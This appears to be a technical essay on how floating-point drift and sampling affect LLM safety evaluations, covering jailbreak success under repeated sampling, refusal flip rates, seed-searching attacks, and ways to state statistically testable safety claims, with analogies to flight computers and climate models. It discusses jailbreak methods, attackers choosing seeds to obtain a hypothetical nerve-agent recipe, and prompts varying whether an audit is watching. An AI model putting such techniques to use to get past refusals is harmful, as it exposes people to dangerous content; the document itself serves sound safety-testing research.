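Two runs of Qwen3-32B give clearer evidence. The model ran locally at temperature zero and had to change how a piece of the web software Django lists its pages. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, and then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. The runs diverged before the model had used any tool, so different tool results can't have caused the split. Numerical drift is the most likely explanation, and repeating the runs with batch-invariant kernels could confirm it.

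This experiment measured success at programming, not safety. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) hypothesizes that rounding errors cause a significant share of failures in multi-agent systems. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) lists floating-point precision as one of several reasons agents behave inconsistently and offers a way to measure how far their runs diverge. No published study appears to have counted how often drift leads an agent to take a harmful action it would otherwise have avoided.

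If each step of a 100-step agent task had an independent 0.16% chance of a safety-relevant flip, about 15% of tasks would contain at least one. The real figure could be far lower, because most steps in most tasks involve no decision about safety, and an agent that starts on a dangerous task may still refuse later. It could also be higher, because an early flip that seems harmless can lead the agent into a situation it would not otherwise have reached. Researchers could measure the effect by running the same agent on ordinary and batch-invariant kernels in identical simulated environments and counting the harmful actions.

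## What a reproducible test result leaves out

A batch-invariant server with greedy decoding always gives the same answer to a given prompt, so a tester can learn it from a single run. According to *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025), nearly all research on jailbreaks uses greedy decoding, although deployed models typically sample their answers. A sampled answer may be harmful even if the greedy one is a refusal. Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that testing one deterministic answer per prompt makes models look safer than they are.

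### The arithmetic of repeated sampling

Suppose a share q of the sampled answers to a prompt are harmful, and someone draws k answers independently. The chance that at least one is harmful is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each independently sampled answer to a prompt has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of getting at least one unsafe answer is about 8% for 8 answers, 15% for 16 and 63% for 100. A greedy test of the same prompt may find no unsafe answer, however often the tester repeats it.

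In the nerve-agent example, greedy decoding produces a refusal, but at temperature 1 the model picks "Sure" 12% of the time. If "Sure" always leads to a recipe, a user who samples eight answers has a 64% chance of getting one. At temperature 0.5, where "Sure" has a probability of 1.8%, the chance falls to 14%.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so an average over many prompts can mislead. Suppose 1% of all sampled answers to 100 prompts are harmful. If the model complies with each prompt 1% of the time, drawing 100 answers per prompt would produce at least one harmful answer for about 63 of the prompts, while a greedy test might find none. If the model always complies with one prompt and never with the others, both sampling and the greedy test would find only that prompt, however many samples are drawn. Real models probably fall in between. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation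 Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that measured jailbreak success rose with the number of answers per prompt, and that much of the increase came from moving from a small number of answers to a moderate one.

A greedy test can also overstate risk. If a model complies with a harmful prompt in 60% of samples, its greedy answer probably complies too, and the test then records a 100% failure rate for that prompt.

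### The experiments of Joshi and colleagues

Joshi and colleagues used harmful requests modeled on standard test sets such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and others disguised as stories or role play. They wrote each request in two versions, one warning that a safety team would audit the answer and one promising that nobody would see it. They give no figures comparing the two.

They compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, drawing up to 32 answers per prompt. They counted an attack as successful if any answer was harmful. In one case study, the greedy answer was safe but 3 of 16 sampled answers were harmful. The table shows their main results.

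| Model | Greedy answer harmful | At least one of eight samples harmful | Difference | Share of risk the greedy test missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B | 52% | 70% | 18 points | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 45% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19% | 45% | 26 points | 58% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 13% | 40% | 27 points | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% | 26 points | 81% |
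| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 points | 89% |

These figures need caution because their caption describes them as coming from simulations, and the paper's safety section does not say how many prompts it used. They are also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that many models reach a success rate of 10% to 30% with 16 or 32 samples. Six of the seven models in the table exceed 30% with only eight samples, and drawing more can't lower the rate. The formula holds regardless of the data, but the size of the gap needs better evidence.

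Joshi and colleagues also claim that more capable models hide more risk. The table gives little support for this, because the greedy and eight-sample rates differ by 25 to 27 points for each of the last five models. The share in the last column rises because the greedy rate falls proportionally faster than the eight-sample rate. Both tests rank the seven models in the same order. On these figures, a greedy test would show a buyer which model is safer, but not how often a persistent user could get a harmful answer.

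The comparison changes both the decoding method, from greedy decoding to sampling, and the number of answers, from one to eight. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) separates the two effects by repeating an experiment by Huang and colleagues. They had tried 49 decoding settings on each prompt and found more successful attacks than with greedy decoding. The new experiment drew 49 answers per prompt from each setting. The increase came from drawing many varied answers and counting a success if any of them was harmful, rather than from the settings. With 50 answers per prompt at a temperature of 2, 83% of the original requests succeeded without rewording.

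Counting an attack as successful if any attempt succeeds also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, 100 harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when answers were checked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% with the model Qwen3 as the judge and 42% in an informal manual review. The paper doesn't settle how many of the extra successes were incoherent answers that the judge mislabeled as harmful.

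### How often refusals change between samples

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) documents a similar experiment more fully. Each of four models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

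Larsen scores a prompt's stability as the share of its answers that have the most common label, and counts a prompt as unstable if it scores below 0.8. If 20 answers include 16 refusals, 3 partial answers and 1 fully compliant answer, the score is 16 / 20 = 0.8, so the prompt narrowly counts as stable despite the compliant answer. A prompt that gets a fully compliant answer every time has the maximum score of 1.

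The flip rate is a stricter measure because it counts every prompt whose answers received more than one label. The table gives the rate over the five seeds at each temperature.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

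Many of these flips involve partial answers rather than a change from refusal to full compliance. Across all 20 settings, the average flip rate was 24.9%. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted them as refusals. Copyright requests also account for much of the instability. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

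Higher temperatures made the labels less consistent but did not make the average answer more harmful. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, though Larsen suggests that some answers were too incoherent to be useful. This fits the finding that the extra risk comes from sampling many times, since a single sampled answer was no more likely to comply than a greedy one.

Larsen also estimates how many attempts an attacker would need. Among the 454 prompt-model pairs that produced at least one fully compliant answer, the median was two attempts. The other 87% of the 3,504 pairs produced no such answer in 20 attempts. Some of the 454 pairs involve prompts that the model complies with most of the time, which lowers the median.

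For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer had the same label as the majority of the five answers 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends testing one answer per prompt for greedy decoding and more at higher temperatures. This is sensible for a service that uses greedy decoding, but the majority label is the wrong measure for a service that samples, because a prompt that gets four refusals and one harmful answer would count as a refusal.

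### Why labels changed at temperature zero

Greedy decoding ignores the seed, so the five answers to each prompt at temperature zero should have been identical. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers for 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Larsen ran the models in vLLM with batches of 32 and no determinism settings, and thinks the differences probably came from floating-point variation in the batched computation.

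The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also caused some of the flips. It ran at its default temperature of 1, so it could give different labels to the same text. Among prompts that got five identical answers, this happened for 1 of 643 with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5.

Those nine flips are a minimum, because the judge could also have been inconsistent on the 722 Qwen 2.5 prompts whose answers differed. If it was inconsistent at the same rate there, it would have produced about 42 more flips, and judging noise could explain roughly 51 of the model's 81 flips at temperature zero. Llama's 5.1% seems less affected, but it may still include some judging noise as well as drift. That rate is far above Kadadekar's corrected rate for batching, partly because Larsen compared five runs and counted changes to and from partial compliance.

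Larsen proposes repeating the test with a deterministic judge and PyTorch's settings for deterministic computation. Those settings make repeated runs of the same workload match, but the test would also need batch-invariant kernels if the mix of requests in each batch varied between runs.

### Random answers that anyone can reproduce

Joshi and colleagues present their results as a case against deterministic inference, which they equate with greedy decoding. The Thinking Machines post treats sampling as a separate issue. It calls varied answers from sampling unsurprising and sets out to remove the variation that remains at temperature zero.

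A deterministic server can still sample. SGLang's manual page *deterministic inference* describes a mode that combines batch-invariant operations with sampling seeds to produce "multiple diverse but reproducible responses". LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also lists sampling as a feature that works with this mode.

Suppose a tester sends the nerve-agent request at temperature 1 with seeds 1 to 100. About 12 of the answers should begin with "Sure". On a batch-invariant server, a second tester who repeated the test with the same model and deployment environment would get the same 100 answers, including the recipes. The test would be bitwise reproducible and would also show the risk that greedy decoding hides.

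The tester has to vary the seed, though. SGLang's deterministic mode uses a seed of 42 by default, so a tester who ran the same prompt 100 times without changing the seed would get the same answer each time. The final test also needs seeds that played no part in the training. If the developer retrains the model until seeds 1 to 100 all produce refusals, that result doesn't show how the model will respond with the other seeds that users will get.

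Ordinary kernels would not replace sampling, because drift would rarely close the logit gap of 2 between "I" and "Sure". A tester could repeat the greedy test a thousand times on a busy server and see only refusals, even though about one in eight sampled answers contained a recipe. Removing the drift would therefore hide almost nothing about the risk from sampling. The objection is a good argument against testing only one answer, but not against deterministic arithmetic.

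Joshi and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend that evaluations use fixed seeds, decoding rules and numbers of samples, and they call exact replay essential for forensic analysis.

How much sampling a test needs also depends on the service. If the service itself uses greedy decoding on batch-invariant kernels, a user who asks for another answer gets the same one, and the 63% figure doesn't apply. The user can still reword the request.

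### Exploits that work every time

Joshi and colleagues also claim in their abstract that determinism makes an exploit reliably reproducible once somebody has found it, but their safety experiments do not test this. The essay *Deterministic, But Not Reliable* similarly argues that a jailbreak is harder to use in an attack if it works only some of the time. It adds that users are less likely to notice a mistake that never varies.

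The protection depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. A jailbreak that works with probability q takes 1/q attempts on average, so one that works 10% of the time takes ten. Someone at a chat window can easily make that many. But an attacker who hides instructions in a web page may get only one chance with each agent that reads it, and the same jailbreak would then fail nine times out of ten. A service that blocks accounts after a few suspicious requests would also limit an attacker's attempts.

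Greedy decoding on a deterministic server removes chance from the model's output. If the model's weights are public and an attacker knows the deployment environment, they can try many jailbreaks in private and use only one that is certain to work.

Determinism also helps defenders. Suppose a user reports a harmful recipe that the model gives in 1% of sampled answers. Without the seed, an engineer would need 100 attempts on average to see it again. With the seed, the prompt and the same environment, the engineer can reproduce the exact answer in one run, find the token where the model began to comply, and check that a new filter blocks the text.

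Exact replay is less useful for checking a retrained model. Retraining changes the logits, so the old seed may produce a different answer even if the model is as likely to comply as before. A refusal with that seed is weak evidence that retraining fixed the fault, so the engineer would have to draw many new samples.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more from determinism depends largely on who knows the seed. If the provider draws a new random seed for each request, logs it and keeps it secret, an attacker faces the same uncertainty as on any server that samples, but the provider can reproduce every answer. If users can choose the seed, an attacker can search for one that produces a harmful recipe and publish it with the prompt. On a batch-invariant server, the same prompt and seed would work for everyone until the provider blocked the request or changed the model or its environment. Secret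 seeds would prevent customers from replaying answers themselves, but the provider could give an auditor the seed for a disputed answer.

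## How to state a safety property that does not depend on the last bit

"The model refuses requests for nerve-agent instructions" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify what counts as a refusal, who decides, how often the model may fail, or which servers the claim covers. A developer who specifies these points can make a claim that holds even if no two servers return the same bits.

### The parts of the claim

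The developer first has to define acceptable outcomes by their content, not their wording. In the nerve-agent example, an answer could be acceptable if it contains nothing that would help a reader make the weapon. That definition covers every wording of a refusal, as well as a harmless answer about the history of chemical weapons treaties.

A person or program then has to judge each answer. Kadadekar and Larsen both found that a judge's mistakes can account for many apparent changes in behaviour. The claim should therefore identify the judge, and the developer should measure how often that judge misses harmful answers.

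The claim also has to specify a population of prompts and a range of deployment environments, and the tests have to sample both. Suppose a service handles 90% of its traffic on one type of GPU and 10% on another. A random sample of 3,000 requests would include about 300 on the less common type. The full sample may be enough for a claim about the whole service, but those 300 requests support a much weaker claim about the less common GPU alone.

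Finally, the developer has to state a permitted failure rate and list the changes that void the claim. Customers who use a model through an API may not know when such a change happens. Joshi and colleagues write that providers may silently put a new version of a model behind the same name. They note that OpenAI warns customers about small changes in output over time and provides a system_fingerprint field to help track them.

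A complete claim for the refusing model might read:

> Version 4 of the model gives an unacceptable answer to fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for help with making a nerve agent. An answer is unacceptable if it contains information that would help a reader make one. Two chemists label each answer using a written guide, and the answer counts as unacceptable if either chemist rejects it or can't decide. The claim covers requests like those that users sent to the service between January and June, but not requests written to defeat the refusal. It applies to Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs, bfloat16 arithmetic, the listed software versions, batches of 1 to 64 requests, and the service's usual mix of temperatures and seeds. In a random sample of 3,000 requests, none received an unacceptable answer, which supports the claim at 95% confidence. The claim lapses if the developer changes the weights, the system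 prompt or the filters, if the service moves outside the listed environments, or if users start to send different kinds of requests.

If rounding occasionally makes the model provide a recipe it would otherwise refuse to give, that failure counts towards the 1 in 1,000. The operator can change the batch size from 8 to 32 without voiding the claim, because the tests covered that range. A new type of GPU would need new tests, and Kadadekar's paired comparison could show whether the new GPU changes many refusals.

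### Borderline cases

This claim still depends on yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a program replaces the chemists and scores each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), with 0.5 or above counting as unacceptable. If an answer scores 0.4999 on one server and 0.5001 on another because of rounding, the two servers will label it differently.

Rounding the scores to one decimal place would turn both into 0.5, but scores of 0.4499 and 0.4501 would become 0.4 and 0.5 and get different labels. A coarser rule moves the boundary but can't remove it, because any rule that turns a continuous score into two labels has one. The last bit can change the label of any input close enough to that boundary. Prompts are made of separate tokens, so there may be no prompt exactly on the boundary, but there are so many possible prompts that a developer should expect some to be very close.

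A coarser claim still helps because fewer answers can break it. Drift in any logit can break a claim that requires identical bits, whereas drift in the scoring program matters to a claim about harm scores only for answers that score near 0.5.

Software engineers described this difficulty long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write their own versions of a program, and the system compares the results so that one team's mistake doesn't decide the output. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that nobody can guarantee consistent results when the versions make decisions by comparing numbers of limited precision. If the safety limit is 100, and one version calculates a pressure of 99.9999 while another calculates 100.0001, only the second will open the relief valve. Correct versions can therefore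 produce completely different outputs, even when the problem seems to have only one right answer, and the system may fail to reach a consensus.

### What happened in flight computers

Many aircraft run the same control software on several computers, called channels, in case one breaks down. Rushby's 1991 NASA report, *Formal Specification and Verification of a Fault-Masking and Transient-Recovery Model*, compares approximate and exact ways of combining the channels' results.

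The AFTI-F16, an experimental fighter, used the approximate method. Each channel read the sensors at a slightly different time and calculated its own commands, and the system accepted results that agreed within a threshold. In ground tests, these timing differences sometimes made the system declare a working channel faulty. The thresholds therefore had to be wide. For outputs, they were 15% plus the variable's rate of change.

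Wide thresholds can hide real faults. Another experimental aircraft, the X-29A, used air data from its nose probe as long as the readings were close enough to those from two side probes. Engineers discovered in a simulation that if the nose probe failed and read zero at low speed, the reading would still fall within the threshold and the aircraft would become unstable. By then, 162 flights had been at risk.

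Even the AFTI-F16's wide thresholds did not prevent disagreements at decision points in the software. On its 44th test flight, small differences in the inputs sent the channels down different paths, and their outputs diverged so widely that each channel marked the others as failed. The pilot flew home on a single digital channel, although no hardware had broken. A change in one token can send a language model's answer down a different path in the same way.

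The engineers fixed this by making the channels vote at some of these decision points, so that all of them took the same path. In one case they added a vote but the program kept using the unvoted value, and the fault returned on the next flight. A chat service could use the same fix by having one judge label each answer once and storing the label. Every filter, log and report would then have to use the stored label instead of calculating a new one.

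According to Rushby, these difficulties led researchers to prefer exact-match voting. The channels run in step and exchange their sensor readings, so they all start from the same data and should calculate identical commands. If one channel's command differs, that channel is faulty.

This is a strong precedent for bitwise determinism where several machines are supposed to perform the same calculation. Only the channels in one aircraft have to match, so different types of hardware don't need to. Tolerances are still needed because sensors are noisy and the software has to average or select their readings. The channels can also all produce the same wrong command. Rushby notes that this kind of redundancy gives no protection against design faults, which every channel shares.

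### A verdict of "undecided"

A judge can also avoid forcing every borderline answer into one of two labels. Let s be an answer's harm score, t the threshold, and d the most that the score of the same text can differ between any two permitted environments. The rule is then:

acceptable if s < t − d

unacceptable if s > t + d

undecided otherwise

Suppose t is 0.50 and d is 0.02.

| Score on one server | Possible scores on other servers | Verdict |
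|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.39 to 0.43 | Acceptable |
| 0.49 | 0.47 to 0.51 | Undecided |
| 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.58 | Unacceptable |

If an answer is acceptable on one server, its score on every other permitted server is below 0.50. Two permitted servers also can't give opposite verdicts, because their scores would have to differ by more than 0.04.

Two servers can still disagree about whether an answer is acceptable or undecided. If one scores it 0.4799 and the other 0.4801, the first would release the answer and the second would hold it for checking. The last bit still matters here, but it only causes an unnecessary check, because the score of 0.4799 guarantees that no permitted server would give that answer a score of 0.50 or higher.

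The operator has to decide what to do with undecided answers. A live service could withhold them or send them to a person, and a tester could count them as failures. The operator could also recalculate the score in a fixed order or with more precision, as MarginGate does for close token choices.

The rule is reliable only if d is a proved limit, like the rounding allowance in Murray's certificates, rather than just the largest difference a tester has measured.

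The margin d also covers only drift in the judge. If drift flips a token in the model's answer, the judge scores a different text, and the score might jump from 0.05 to 0.95. To rule that out, the developer would have to apply a margin to the model's token choices too, and treat a step as undecided whenever the logit gap is too small. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* gives the logit gaps at 32,640 steps for Qwen2.5-0.5B in float16, which show how quickly the undecided share grows.

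| Logit gap required | Steps left undecided |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 7.9% |
| 0.25 | 17.5% |
| 0.5 | 31.8% |
| 1 | 52.4% |
| 2 | 75.0% |

A required gap of 0.1 would have covered the largest drift in that run, but it would have left about one step in 13 undecided.

These shares come from a model reading general text, where many next words are plausible. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the setting affected the undecided share more than model size did. With a required gap of 4, about 80% of steps were undecided when two 7-billion-parameter base models (models not trained to follow instructions) read general text, compared with 40.9% when a small instruction-trained model answered mathematics questions. A developer therefore has to measure the undecided share on the kind of answers the claim covers.

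### Training for wider gaps

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried to make close choices rarer by training. They fine-tuned models with an extra penalty that applies whenever the logit gap is below a target m:

penalty = max(0, m − gap)

With a target of 1.5, the penalty is 1.1 for a gap of 0.4 and zero for a gap of 2. The penalty applies to the gap between the model's top two tokens, whether or not either is correct. An earlier version was meant to widen the correct token's lead instead, but it often raised a low-ranked token until it nearly tied with the leader, and the median gap fell from 1.125 to 0.625.

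In the main experiment, they trained an instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-0.5B on school mathematics problems, then compared the answers it gave when run alone with those it gave in batches of 32. "None" in the table means ordinary fine-tuning without the penalty.

| Target gap | Flips in about 30,000 steps | Correct answers | Largest gap at a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 197 | 35.9% | 0.500 |
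| 0.375 | 177 | 34.7% | 0.625 |
| 0.75 | 139 | 33.5% | 0.875 |
| 1.5 | 128 | 33.1% | 0.625 |

The largest target reduced flips by 35% and lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The smallest target reduced flips by only 10% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, a loss small enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.33). The paper's summary combines these results, reporting 35% fewer flips with an accuracy loss of 1.3 to 2.9 points. Ordinary fine-tuning is a first step with less of a downside. In another test, it removed 22% of the flips compared with the original model and made the model better at predicting text.

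The training did not improve the worst case. It changes the gaps but not the rounding, and the measured drift was the same before and after. The remaining flips occurred at a median gap of 0.125 in every version, and the largest gap at a flip was no smaller than before. A developer could use this training to reduce the number of undecided steps but would still need the same margin.

Even that benefit disappears when the required gap is wide. The penalty widened the narrowest gaps, but some of the widest ones shrank because training did not reward gaps above the target. The trained model had 14% to 19% fewer undecided steps than before when the required gap was below 2, but slightly more when it was 8, the gap Chu and colleagues needed for Qwen2.5-7B.

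The improvement also did not carry over from mathematics to programming problems, and the experiments did not test refusals. Using this penalty to protect refusals would add a risk because it strengthens whichever token is ahead. If "Sure" narrowly led "I" for some nerve-agent request, the penalty would widen that lead and make the model comply more reliably. The developer would have to correct such answers before applying the penalty.

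### How many tests a failure rate needs

A developer who permits a small failure rate doesn't have to rule out every flip and can count failures instead. As in Kadadekar's test of batch-invariant kernels, n independent trials with a failure rate of p have a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of showing no failures, and the tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p that makes this less than 5%. The remaining values satisfy

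p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 trials and no failures, the limit is 0.0998%, or just under 1 in 1,000. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) applies the same formula to AI agents that pass n replay checks and calls the result a "probabilistic safety certificate". The certificate limits how far an agent's computation can depart from its declared model's, but not how often that model gives a harmful answer.

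A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. A tester who saw one failure in 3,000 trials could claim only that the failure rate is below 0.16%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the tester would need about 4,750 trials with at most one failure. The tester also has to choose the number of trials in advance, because someone who restarted after every failure would eventually get a clean run, even from a model that fails too often.

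The trials must be independent. Sending one prompt 3,000 times to a deterministic server with greedy decoding counts as one trial. If the tester writes ten versions of each of 300 requests, and the model treats all versions of a request alike, the test is about as strong as one with 300 independent trials.

The tester needs more trials if the judge misses some unacceptable answers. If the judge catches only 80% of them, regardless of the request, a true failure rate of 0.1% produces a detected failure rate of 0.08%. The tester would then need about 3,750 trials without a detected failure instead of 3,000.

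Drift does not weaken the bound as long as the tests run under the same conditions as the service. The tester doesn't need to know whether a failure came from rounding, sampling or the model's training, because every failure counts. But if the tester sends requests one at a time to an otherwise idle server, the bound doesn't apply to a busy one.

Testing of this kind becomes impractical when the permitted rate is very low. Rushby cites a requirement that passenger aircraft have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour. Demonstrating this by the 3/n rule would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Engineers need other evidence for these claims, such as proofs about the design.

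### Prompts that an attacker chooses

The 3/n bound limits an average over the tested population. Let w(x) be the share of that population made up by prompt x, and let f(x) be the chance that the model gives an unacceptable answer to it. The failure rate is then

p = Σₓ w(x) f(x)

Suppose one prompt in a million always produces a nerve-agent recipe. It adds 0.0001 percentage points to the failure rate, and a random sample of 3,000 prompts has about a 0.3% chance of including it. An attacker who finds that prompt can send it every time and always get the recipe, so a low average failure rate places no limit on the attacker's success.

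A developer could hire people to write attacks and treat each attack as a trial. If 3,000 independent attacks all failed, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound on the success rate of the same kind of attack by people with similar skills. Real attackers learn from their failures, though, so their attempts aren't independent. Somebody may also later invent a method that none of the testers knew.

### Climate models without identical bits

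Climate scientists have used a statistical test in place of bit-for-bit comparison since 2015. The Community Earth System Model, a climate simulation program, gives identical results when rerun on the same machine with the same settings and number of processors. A new compiler or computer changes the rounding, and the differences spread quickly because the simulated weather is chaotic. Hammerling and Baker (2020), in *The Use of Large Ensembles in Climate-Model Consistency Testing*, write that bit-for-bit reproducibility is infeasible in virtually every situation of practical interest, such as moving the program to a new type of computer.

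Climate modelers used to check a new machine by simulating several hundred years of climate on it, comparing the results with those from a trusted machine and asking a senior scientist to approve them. *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (Baker, Hammerling and colleagues, 2015) describes a faster and less subjective replacement.

They first ran 151 one-year simulations on a trusted machine that differed only in their starting temperatures, by about 0.00000000000001. The spread of the results shows how much the simulated climate varies when nothing important has changed. For each run, they averaged 120 variables over the globe and the year. Many of these variables rise and fall together, so they used principal component analysis to convert them into uncorrelated scores called components.

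To check a new machine or program version, a user makes three more one-year runs and compares 50 components with the original 151 runs. A component fails in a run if its value lies more than two standard deviations from the mean of the original runs. The new setup fails the test if at least three components each fail in at least two of the three runs.

These rules make false alarms rare. When nothing has changed, a component fails a given run about 5% of the time. If the runs are independent, the chance that it fails at least two of three is

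3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

With 50 independent components, the chance that at least three do so is about 0.6%, close to the 0.5% false-alarm rate that Baker and colleagues found by simulation.

They tried the test on changes whose effects they thought they knew, and then on other computers.

| What changed | Components that failed at least two runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler or processing method, five cases | 0 to 2 | Passed |
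| Settings that affect the climate, ten cases | 9 to 45 | Failed |
| A setting for horizontal diffusion | 1 | Passed |
| Other computers, six setups | 0 or 1 | Passed |
| Other computers, three setups | 4 or 5 | Failed |

The test has also found real errors. An early version exposed a mistake in the cloud code that affected only one of the supported computers. Later, a new version of the sea-ice code failed the test on every computer. Its developers had not expected it to change the climate, and the investigation found several errors. A test of bit equality could not have distinguished such errors from ordinary rounding, because both make the bits differ.

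The three computers that failed narrowly illustrate the boundary problem. Baker and colleagues retested two of them, comparing eight sets of runs from each with four different collections of reference runs. Whichever collection they used, some sets passed and others failed. They call these cases borderline and acknowledge that it is hard to tell a bug from natural variability. The test returns only a pass or a fail, but "undecided" would have suited these results better.

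A failure also doesn't identify its cause. *Finding the Root Causes of Statistical Inconsistency in Community Earth System Model* describes detection as only the first step, since the cause may be anywhere in a very large program. Bitwise determinism is more useful for that kind of debugging.

The developers keep the test valid by producing new reference runs whenever they make a scientific change that they know alters the simulated climate, usually several times a year. In *The ensemble consistency test*, Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025) extend the test to MPAS, a separate atmospheric model.

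Passing the climate test is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the 0.5% figure limits how often the test rejects a sound setup, not how often it accepts a faulty one. A climate setup passes unless the test finds evidence of a difference, whereas the refusal claim requires the developer to show that failures are rare.

The choice of what to measure also matters. Baker and colleagues had expected the change in horizontal diffusion to fail the test, but it passed because it mainly affects small-scale events and extremes, such as heavy rain, and the test measures only yearly global averages. Similarly, a test that compared a chat model's average refusal rate before and after an update could miss a new weakness if the model began to comply with nerve-agent requests but refused slightly more often on other topics.
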